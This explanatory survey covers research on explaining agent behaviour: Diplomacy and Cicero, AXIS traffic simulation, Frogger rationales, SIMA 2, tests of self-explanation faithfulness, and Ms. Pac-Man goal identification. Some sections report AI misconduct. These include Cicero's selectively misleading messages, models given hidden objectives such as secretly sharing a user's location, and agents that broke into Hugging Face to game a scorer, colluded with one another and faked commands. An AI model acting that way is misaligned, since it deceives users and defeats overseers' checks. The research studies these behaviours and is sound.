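| Correlation with Austria | | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Average if Austria makes the move | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Change in standard deviations | +0.63 | +0.82 | −1.26 |

The correlations show that Austria and Italy were already at odds, and the last row shows that the move hurts Italy and helps Turkey. The probable orders show that Italy is likely to try to take Constantinople. Together, these suggest that Austria is backing Turkey to contain Italy.

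The numbers don't prove that Austria supports Turkey to keep Constantinople safe because, like belief maps, they include side effects. Austria might mainly be trying to win Turkey's friendship. Ward and colleagues' test would help by checking whether Austria would still support Turkey if Constantinople were certain to be safe.

Orner and colleagues also interpret the last row as Austria signalling friendliness to Turkey and hostility to Italy. But the orders are simultaneous, so nobody can respond to the signal within the simulated turn. Any later gratitude from Turkey affects the result only if the network's estimate of the position happens to include it. The viewer can see how Turkey fares but has to guess how it will react.

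To check the correlations, two Diplomacy players named the friendliest and most hostile powers on 30 boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlations scored 0.74 on the powers the stronger player named as most hostile (compared with 0.55 for random rankings), but only 0.66 on those the player named as friendliest (compared with 0.58). They agreed better with the weaker player, scoring 0.81 on hostile powers and 0.78 on friendly ones.

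### Promises that cost nothing

The researchers also invented a game in which three suspects try to avoid prison for a robbery. The suspects exchange private messages for four rounds, then each declares the other two innocent or guilty. If everyone declares everyone innocent, they each get 5 years. If two blame the third and clear each other, those two go free and the third gets 20 years.

In a single game, a player never does worse by blaming both of the others, whatever the others do. Players can therefore promise to declare someone innocent and break that promise without penalty. GPT-4 played all three suspects, with instructions to be a con artist, an honest "simple-person" or a selfish but fairly honest politician. In one game the con artist told the simple person, "We stick together, no matter what", and then declared both of the others guilty.

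The first method ignores what such promises say and simulates what happens after them. For example, the researchers wrote a friendly and a hostile message from the politician to the simple person and estimated how many years in prison each suspect would get.

| Message | Con artist | Simple person | Politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 17 | 2 | 5 |
| Hostile | 0 | 18 | 14 |

The friendly message is valuable because it leads the two of them to side against the con artist. A con artist's promise should look different, because the simulated con artist can break it. But this works only if the simulation has the right personalities, which the players didn't know. Someone explaining a real negotiation would have to guess them, and a wrong guess about who keeps promises would make the explanation wrong.

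Showing the most probable actions worked badly here. To get a single prediction, the researchers had GPT-4 always output the most likely next word. In one case, this predicted that the con artist would go free while the others got 20 years each. That outcome never appeared when GPT-4 generated text with the usual randomness.

### Whether the explanations changed people's minds

For the Diplomacy study, Orner and colleagues recruited 26 people who knew the rules and kept 23. Each person saw three boards, each with a different type of explanation. Every board came with two strategies, one of which had done better in simulations. Before and after each explanation, participants rated how willing they were to play each strategy and how well they understood its effects on allies and enemies.

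| Explanation | More willing to play the better strategy | Less willing to play the worse one | Said they understood the effects better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' probable orders | 57% | 52% | 23% |
| Results for each player and correlations | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| All of these | 65% | 57% | 41% |

All of these shifts were statistically significant except the 23% shift. That fits the design of the methods, since a list of orders doesn't show who benefits from them.

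The study of the robbery game used 38 graduate students in computer science, each of whom saw up to three conversations and compared two possible messages. They moved towards the message with the better expected result in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%. Their view of which suspect was more friendly and trustworthy shifted in the expected direction 59% of the time and in the other direction 9% of the time. Their ratings of their own understanding rose only 30% of the time. The researchers excluded five people who said they didn't understand the explanations, so these figures are probably better than they would be in practice.

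Both studies show the explanations are persuasive. They don't show that people can tell a good explanation from a bad one, because the "better" option was always the one the simulations favoured, and most of the explanations displayed those results. No one had to identify a player's goal, either. GPT-4 was just as easy to persuade. It chose the better message 275 times out of 300 with the explanations, but chose whichever message came first 291 times without them.

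### Asking a simulator why a car changed lanes

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that answers questions about vehicles in simulated traffic. A language model can query a simulator about what a vehicle was doing at a given moment, or have it replay the scene with a vehicle added, removed or made to act differently. The model revises its explanation after each result and stops when it judges that it has enough information, or after ten rounds.

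In the researchers' example, someone asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane.

| Query | What the simulator returned | What the model concluded |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | Changing lanes to the right | It was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| What if vehicle 1 weren't there? | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 was responding to vehicle 1 |
| What if vehicle 0 had kept to its lane from step 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have been less safe and less efficient |
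| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | Giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final answer is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had moved into its path and was slowing it down. The second and third queries support this well. The conclusion about vehicle 2 is weaker, because the model only checked what vehicle 2 was doing and didn't try removing it. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 answered that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space, which misses that vehicle 1 was in the way.

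According to the researchers' description of the scene, vehicle 0 had also worked out that vehicle 1 was slowing down to turn right at the junction. Vehicle 0 therefore changed lanes partly because of a belief about another driver's goal. Some of the models' answers mention the turn, but none of the four queries tests whether it mattered. The model could have asked what vehicle 0 would have done if vehicle 1 had cut in and then driven straight.

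Explanations that involve beliefs are harder to get right when a vehicle is hidden. In another scene, a building blocks vehicle 0's view to the left. Vehicle 0 sees vehicle 1 stop on the main road, infers that a car must be coming from behind the building, and stops too. If the model removed vehicle 1, it would also remove vehicle 0's only sign of the hidden car. Vehicle 0 might then drive on, and the model could wrongly conclude that vehicle 0 had been giving way to vehicle 1. In the tests, the models either missed hidden causes or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. They also mostly ignored irrational drivers, because they never tested what would happen if someone broke the rules.

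### A language model as the judge

The evaluation used 22 questions about the ten scenes and had no human participants. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing the answer with an expert's description of the scene. It also took the goal identification test, choosing from four possible goals after reading each answer.

| Model | Correctness alone | Correctness with AXIS | Goals identified alone | Goals identified with AXIS |
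|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 11 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 10 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 12 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 11 of 22 | 11 of 22 |

The paper's 23% improvement in goal identification is relative, and for GPT-4.1 it amounts to three more correct answers. Claude identified the goal 56% of the time with no explanation, so the models' unaided explanations hardly helped. AXIS explanations from two of the models made Claude better at predicting the vehicle's next action, and those from three made it worse.

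The comparison also favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers used the answer from the round Claude had rated highest, out of about five on average, while a model on its own had only one attempt. The 2025 preprint by Gyevnár and colleagues gives averages over all rounds, by which AXIS still improved correctness in 18 of 25 combinations of model and ordinary scene, but in only 4 of 10 when another driver behaved irrationally. These averages include early answers based on partial information, so they probably understate AXIS's performance slightly. One of the expert descriptions in the preprint also gives the wrong direction for the car's lane change, so Claude may have marked down some correct answers.

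The satisfaction and completeness ratings are even harder to interpret. Claude often gave low marks because an answer left out exact times and distances, details that people may well consider unnecessary. The researchers say a study with people should come next.

### What the two kinds of answer rest on

Both methods get their evidence by simulating what the other agents would do, so the evidence is only as good as those simulated agents. The methods differ in what they compare. AXIS changes one thing about the scene and checks whether the vehicle still acts the same way. If vehicle 0 stays in its lane after vehicle 1 is removed, that is direct evidence about vehicle 0's own choice, at least when the simulator runs the same planning program as the vehicle.

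Orner and colleagues' method keeps the action and shows what it leads to. A good result for Austria shows that attacking Venice was a good idea, but the policy network may have chosen the attack for a different reason.

But AXIS can lose some of its advantage when it puts the results into words. The language model selects which replays to run and which to mention, and it can draw a bad conclusion from a good simulation. Orner and colleagues show the numbers directly, so no information is lost in a summary, but viewers have to work out the reason themselves.

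### What to tell an opponent

Orner and colleagues wrote their explanations for the player the agent represents. Suppose the same position came up in the version of Diplomacy with messages, and Italy asked what Austria's army was for. "To attack Venice" would be a faithful and clear answer, but disastrous for Austria, because Italy would defend Venice. The same answer would be fine for a spectator who can't talk to the players.

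*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's Cicero planned moves for itself and the player it was talking to, then used a language model to write messages that matched those plans. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average.

The researchers based each message on the move that Cicero intended to make at that point, which made Cicero honest and good at coordinating. But it also meant that Cicero might tell players which of their territories it was about to attack. So the researchers added a filter that estimated how the other players would react to each message and dropped messages that would make Cicero's planned move less successful.

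One of their examples shows how much an honest agent can hide. Cicero, playing England, plans to land an army in Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves and asks Russia only whether it minds an army in Norway. Nothing in the message to Russia is false, but a Russian player who took it as an account of England's plans would be badly misled. Miller's warning about explanations designed to win trust applies here, because the filter selects messages for their effect on the listener.

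Cicero's messages were also mostly about what it would do and rarely about why. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the planned moves gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. Players could also have used the fact that Cicero was an AI against it. The researchers report in the paper's supplement that some players in earlier games without messages had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

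Keeping quiet only partly solves the problem. If an agent explains its harmless moves but refuses to discuss its attacks, every refusal is a warning. To avoid this, it would also have to decline some harmless questions, which would make it less useful to its allies. Allies can also pass on what they hear. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later assessment of Cicero's play, lists sharing information about third parties among the main things Diplomacy players write about.

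How much an agent can safely say depends largely on whether the listener gains when the agent loses. Orner and colleagues' correlations estimate something close to this, so an agent could use them to decide whom to tell, though in Diplomacy an ally may become an enemy by the next turn. Drivers' interests mostly coincide, so a car can usually tell everyone that it plans to turn. But if a car announced that it would always brake for anyone cutting in, more people might cut in.

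Auditors need the full reason, but they don't need it in front of the other players. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play poker and record, before each action, their reason for it and their current view of each opponent. Another model and a rule-based checker then compared these records with facts such as the odds of winning the hand. The stated reasons mostly matched the facts before the first shared cards appeared, but less often afterwards, when decisions were more complicated. An opponent who could read such a record during the game would have a large advantage.

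Auditors can also compare what agents told their rivals with what the agents did. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models acting as judges looked for broken promises in eight games per model, and found the fewest with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the most with Kimi K2. *Age of LLM* (2026) made a similar comparison in a war game. The models openly announced 48% of their 46 missile launches, and the rest came with a message that didn't announce the launch outright.

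An agent whose move doesn't match its message may have lied, or it may have changed its plan after sending the message. Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and drop that plan a minute later. To distinguish the two, an auditor would need to know what the agent was planning when it sent the message.

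## Agents that explain themselves in free text, from Frogger to language models

An auditor could ask an agent what it was planning if it could answer in ordinary language. The first game-playing agents that could do so had learned to imitate people talking about their own play. Agents built on large language models write fluently about their goals whether or not their accounts are accurate.

### Teaching a frog to give reasons

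In the arcade game Frogger, the player gets a frog across a busy road, then across a river by jumping between floating logs. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior". The early work relied on artificial sentences. As *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) recounts, 12 players explained 225 moves, and the researchers wrote a grammar that produced sentences like theirs. The researchers then showed 53 people videos of three agents that explained themselves in different styles.

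Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the artificial sentences with real speech. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain the move aloud. Software transcribed their explanations, and the players could correct the text. This produced over 2,000 moves with explanations.

A neural network then learned to turn game situations into sentences, much as a translation program turns French into English. Its input was a list of symbols for the board's contents, plus the frog's position, latest move and remaining lives. The researchers trained two versions. The "focused-view" version received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog, which was also all a reinforcement learning agent needed to play well. The "complete-view" version received the whole board, with about a fifth of the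 squares replaced by dummy values so that the network wouldn't learn from coincidences.

| The frog's move | Focused-view reason | Complete-view reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right | There were cars to the left and in front | A more central position leaves more time to react to cars from either side |
| Down | It would otherwise have fallen off | The middle log wasn't going to arrive in time |

### What people made of the frog's reasons

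In the first study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one that the researchers considered the best in their collection of human explanations, and one picked at random from that collection. Participants rated how much each explanation gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's explanations scored higher than the random ones on all four, but lower than the best human ones. A random explanation is easy to beat, since it may mention a truck when the frog is on a log. But one participant complained that the focused-view explanations also mentioned things that weren't there.

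Another 65 people compared the two styles. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent when it used the complete-view style, and 15 when it used the focused-view style. Ehsan and colleagues also asked which style people would want from a companion robot. People preferred the complete-view style by 46 to 17 if the robot had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 if it had done something unexpected. They said that the complete-view explanations took in the whole picture and showed planning, while the focused-view ones seemed to come from an agent that thought "in the spur of the moment".

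But both styles explained the same moves, so the frog's play gave no reason to have more confidence in one than in the other. Ehsan and colleagues took the moves from human players rather than an agent and had the network explain them, so the studies measured how people respond to the text, not how well it accounts for an agent's choices.

The network couldn't have accounted for those choices anyway, because its only inputs are the board and the move, not the agent's policy. Two agents that make the same move on the same board for different reasons will get the same explanation. If an agent moved right at random to explore, the network would still give a reason. The complete-view version can also mention a log that an agent with a 7 × 7 view couldn't have seen. StarCraft commentators risk the same mistake when they can see an army that the player can't. People preferred the complete-view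 style by about three to one, even though its explanations are more likely to be unfaithful.

Ehsan and colleagues openly accept a less accurate account of the agent in exchange for an immediate answer. They define a rationale as what a person might say in the same situation, and argue that people also communicate well by giving plausible motives, even when those motives don't match what went on in their heads. Such rationales may be good enough for a game companion, but they're a poor basis for deciding whether to rely on an agent, as the study showed when it asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand the frog. Some answered by considering whether they would have given the same reason.

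### What SIMA 2 says it is doing

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional video games by watching the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It is built on a small version of Gemini, the company's language model, which writes private reasoning, messages to the user, and commands that software converts into key presses. According to the company's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent can tell users what it intends to do and describe the steps it is taking.

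The SIMA Team's technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes how the agent learned to talk this way. Most of its training data came from recordings of people playing, which contain no reasoning. The team therefore had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a relatively small number of successful recordings, matching the text to what was on the screen and what the player did. SIMA 2 thus learned to give reasons from a model's guesses about why people made their moves, whereas the Frogger players had explained their own moves.

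The team saw a similar problem with the instructions in its data. Some players had described their actions only afterwards, and the team notes that such descriptions aren't causally tied to what the player intended. It also recorded pairs of people in which one gave instructions before the other carried them out.

SIMA 2 has an important advantage over the frog because it can write its reasoning before it acts and then take that text into account. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and then walked there. The reasoning may well have helped to produce the walk, whereas the frog's explanations could never influence its moves.

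The report does not show how often SIMA 2 acts on the intentions it states. After the agent had learned from the recordings, the team trained it further with rewards for completing tasks and for correctly answering questions about the game world. Neither reward directly depends on whether the agent's stated intention is the one it acts on. The report's quantitative tests also measure task success, using game data, text on the screen or the verdicts of five human raters. The examples of dialogue and reasoning are illustrations, which show only that SIMA 2 can state a sensible intention.

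Researchers could fairly easily test whether the text guides the agent's actions. They could tell the agent to go to any house it likes, let it write down which one it has chosen, and then edit that text to name a different house. If the agent still walks to the first house, the text only described its choice and didn't guide it. Wang and colleagues checked poker-playing models less directly, by comparing the models' reasons with the facts of the game. This can show that a reason was wrong, but not that a correct reason led to the bet.

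### Whether self-explanations help to predict a model

Language models that answer questions instead of playing games provide more evidence. These models explain their own answers, whereas the models in AXIS used a simulator to explain the behavior of other vehicles.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model chose between two answers about cases from seven datasets and explained its choice. For example, it had to decide whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was about to leave. Another model then predicted the first model's answer in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases came from the same datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, and five models served as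 predictors.

The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of correct predictions. For instance, if the explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Explanations couldn't have removed every error, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a gain of 36%, but even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached only 78%.

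Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died again. Although the principle would justify the first choice, it can't have decided the second. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

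*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) included people as well as models. It used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. They predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways, for instance by replacing "all" with "some" or by adding a relevant fact.

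| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

By the paper's breakdown, that is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of this small improvement may come from extra time to think, because people always saw the explanations on their second attempt. But their confidence rose by more than a point. People who become much more confident but barely more accurate are arguably worse off, at least if they act on their predictions.

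The volunteers' notes show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer read in an explanation that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, decided that the model would call police officers' work dangerous, and dropped a correct prediction. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question.

Language models benefited much more than people from the same kind of help. When Hong and Roth used models as the predictors, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. This is a reason for caution about Mayne and colleagues' results, because all their predictors were models.

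### Why predictive help does not show faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. That seems right, except when a model answers at random. But an explanation that helps with prediction isn't necessarily faithful, because it may name something that only correlates with the real cause.

Suppose a model decides whether patients have heart disease purely by age, but cites the patient's cholesterol to explain one of its answers. In real data, older patients often have higher cholesterol. Imagine ten similar patients, and suppose any change in age is large enough to change the model's answer.

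| What differs from the first patient | Number of patients | The model's answer | Prediction based on its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and cholesterol | 6 | Changes | Changes (right) |
| Age only | 2 | Changes | Stays the same (wrong) |
| Cholesterol only | 2 | Stays the same | Changes (wrong) |

An observer who has no explanation and expects the answer to stay the same will be right about two patients, while one who believes the explanation will be right about six. The formula above gives a gain of (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 50%, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved, even though the explanation is completely false. Only the four patients in the last two rows show that it is false. Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real data to make them realistic, but this also preserves many of the links between features that let a false explanation lead to correct predictions.

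Another of their experiments suggests that this is a real possibility. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements helped almost as much as the originals, even though the models that wrote them had no access to how the first model had reached its answer.

| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from an outsider's explanations |
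|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were more useful for prediction than outsiders' explanations, which is evidence that they contain information about the model that outsiders lack. This was true even of the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out any reasoning before they answer. But outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, and only the remaining tenth bears on whether a model is reporting its own reasons. Most of what makes a self-explanation useful for prediction therefore seems to be something any well-informed commentator could have supplied, as Artosis tried to do for AlphaStar.

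Hong and Roth make the same distinction. They say their results don't show that self-explanations are faithful, because an explanation can improve predictions even if the model made it up afterwards.

### Changing only the words

If an explanation reports something real, it shouldn't change when only the wording around it does. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a system designed to reject every attempt for a new reason. At every step, the model also had to describe its state and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

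The models had a second tool that was supposed to clear "processing strain" and return them to a neutral state, but it only replied that the reset was complete. After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although they were no closer to finishing. In one run, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic".

Models chose when to use the tool, so their ratings might have been about to fall anyway. To check this, Szeider gave the models in other runs a tool that plainly reported the system's status. All four models lowered their ratings less after using this tool, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for GPT-5.1. Most of the effect came from how the tool was described in advance. The soothing description lowered ratings by 1.29 points even when the tool's reply was neutral.

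Szeider also told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress. Gemini and Grok still reported relief. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

The models may have written whatever suited the description, making their reports unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported accurately, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. Szeider leaves this open, but points out that either way the reports can't be used to judge how the task is going. The second explanation does weaken the title's claim, though, since a person who takes a break from a hopeless form may honestly feel better while the form remains hopeless.

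These were also reports of strain, which the models had to give on a numerical scale, not explanations of goals. Statements about goals may be either more or less stable than these ratings. Someone could test this with a StarCraft agent that reads a description of each building before it plays. One description could call the supply depot a source of supply and another a fortification, with the rules unchanged. If the agent builds the same depots at the same times but starts to say that it wants a wall, its explanations come from the description.

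### Judging explanations by their usefulness

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They consider such explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very useful. They suggest treating the explanations as arguments for people to weigh. For instance, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

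They argue in part that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. These tests typically change the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. But a missing comma may change a model's answer, the answer may differ on a second run, or the model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. They also argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so it can't be reporting on that process. Mayne and colleagues found that models explained themselves slightly better than outsiders could, which counts against the strongest version of this claim.

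The proposal works well for questions about the world. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, whether or not the model used that argument to reach it. But why an agent did something is a question about the agent. The argument "A depot at the top of the ramp helps against early raids" is useful to someone learning StarCraft, but it doesn't help a teammate who needs to know whether this agent will still build there when no raid is coming.

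Herrewijnen and colleagues call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments instead of faithful accounts. The two are consistent if the advice applies to decisions about diagnoses and the warning applies to decisions about the model itself, such as whether to trust it with the next patient.

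### Training models to report hidden objectives

The models discussed so far had no particular reason to mislead anyone, but an agent trying to hide its goal could give a false answer on purpose. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make models more likely to admit to hidden goals.

Their method starts with factual questions, which are much simpler than hidden goals. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The model answered a question wrongly in half of them and correctly in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

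Next, the researchers gave the model longer tasks, each with a hidden objective to pursue without getting caught. In one, it had to arrange travel for a conference while booking only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside address. The system prompt (the developer's instructions, which the user doesn't see) contained the objective and an order to keep it confidential. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was.

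| | Ordinary GPT-4.1 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden objective (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective recovered | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |

The F1 score combines the share of hidden objectives that the questions uncovered with the share of admissions that were true. A perfect score is 1. The trained model almost never admitted to an objective it didn't have. Li and colleagues also gave it an innocent cover story to use if it slipped up, but in three of the four tasks this didn't change how much it revealed.

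When the researchers trained the model to admit wrong answers that it hadn't itself learned to give, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. The training also worked better when the admissions matched what the model believed. On questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to admit the real error helped little, while training it to report its own mistaken view restored much of the effect. The model seems to have learned something about reporting what it takes to be true.

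However, the hidden objectives were written in the prompt, so the model could report them by repeating what it had read. In one variation, ordinary GPT-4.1 did the tasks and the trained model answered questions about them. The trained model recovered less than it had when answering about its own tasks, but still far more than the untrained model had revealed about itself. Because the objectives in this variation were another model's, the trained model didn't need introspection to report them. Li and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to goals that a model picks up in training, and that the method can only work if the model can put its goal into words. A StarCraft agent that had learned to hoard marines, for example, might be unable to identify that as its goal.

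The model achieved its hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and it admitted to having been given the objective just as readily when it had failed. The confession is still useful, since anyone would want to know about the instruction, but it shows only that the model had an objective, not that the objective explains a particular action. If the model books an American Airlines flight that is also the only one available, "I was told to book American" is true, but the instruction may have made no difference.

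The training also made the model somewhat less obedient in general, which may explain part of the result, because the model could only confess by disobeying the order to keep quiet. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed but wasn't the main cause. The training didn't make the model any less likely to carry out its hidden objectives.

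### A question of motive after a real attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Individual agents joined in because they thought helping the others find a way to cheat would be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

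The evidence was what the agents had written at the time: more than 70,000 messages and files they had posted for each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their private reasoning. Some of it distinguishes the two possible motives well. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they still wanted details about how the scorer worked that would help them trick it.

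The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and there was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts. They showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

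## Whether people can tell Ms. Pac-Man's goal from an explanation

METR's investigators had to infer the agents' motive from what the agents wrote, and they had no answer key to check it against. Researchers who train an agent themselves do have one, because they know what they rewarded it for. They can therefore use goal identification to test explanations. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran this test with four kinds of explanation. (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning.)

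The researchers used the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which players move through a maze full of dots while ghosts chase them. A player who touches a ghost normally loses a life. But eating one of the maze's four energy pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them. The researchers trained four agents on different rewards.

| Goal | Reward | How often the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
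| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Every two or three steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 for staying alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for staying alive | Every step |

They included the last goal because no sensible player would have it, and people who debug agents need explanations that also work for strange behaviour.

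### What participants saw

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question paired a screenshot with an explanation of what one of the agents would do there. Participants picked one of the four goals and rated their confidence.

| Explanation | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Video | What the agent had done after a similar position in the past |
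| Reward forecast | A bar chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, with a written summary |
| Next move | A sentence naming the agent's next action |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's next action |

To find a clip for the video, a program compares the activity inside the agent's neural network with its activity in stored positions, picks the closest match and plays what came next. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) also reports an earlier survey in which people saw two such clips of five seconds each.

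The forecast comes from an agent that learns to predict the reward at each future step separately, a method Towers and colleagues had proposed the year before. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turned those numbers into a sentence. In one of Towers's examples, GPT-4o was given only the numbers and wrote that rewards peaked "approximately every 6 to 7 timesteps". When it was also given the rules of the game, it listed nine steps at which the agent would probably eat dots, on average four steps apart. Participants presumably saw the first kind of summary, since the second would give the goal away. But the two summaries of the same forecast don't agree well on the timing of rewards, which people needed to tell three of the goals apart.

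The researchers used 20 screenshots and explained all four agents' choices for each one, so people couldn't tell the goal from the screenshot alone. Someone who ignored the explanations would have been right 25% of the time on average, even if they always picked their favourite answer.

### Which goals people recognised

The columns for single goals show how many answers were right out of about 100.

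| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Next move | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

With 400 answers per explanation, guessing would usually produce an accuracy between about 21% and 29%. People did clearly better than this only with the video and the forecast. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine with the forecast, eight with the next move and five with the saliency map. Guessing would produce about five.

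Even with the video, people were wrong almost half the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that wanted pills and ghosts 46 times and identified it correctly 41 times. The two goals produce similar play, since an agent eating all the dots may well pick up a pill on the way. People also chose pills and ghosts more than any other answer, 153 times out of 400, which partly explains that goal's high score.

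The agent whose goal was to lose a life was hard to recognise for a different reason. It runs towards ordinary ghosts, which can look like hunting, and avoids blue ones until they change back, which can look like trying to survive. One participant asked of an agent in the videos, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" The question is reasonable, since Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes played badly.

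The forecast came second because "lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards. People could recognise it without understanding anything else about the chart, and they did so 50.5% of the time. When the rewards were positive, people mostly ruled that goal out. Among the remaining three, they chose correctly in 89 of 275 cases (32%), and guessing would give 33%. The chart contained enough information to tell these three apart, because a reward at every step looks quite different from one every 20 or 30 steps. But people had to know how each goal was rewarded and connect that to the bars. They mistook the agent trying to survive for the dot-eating one 42 times and recognised it only 27 times.

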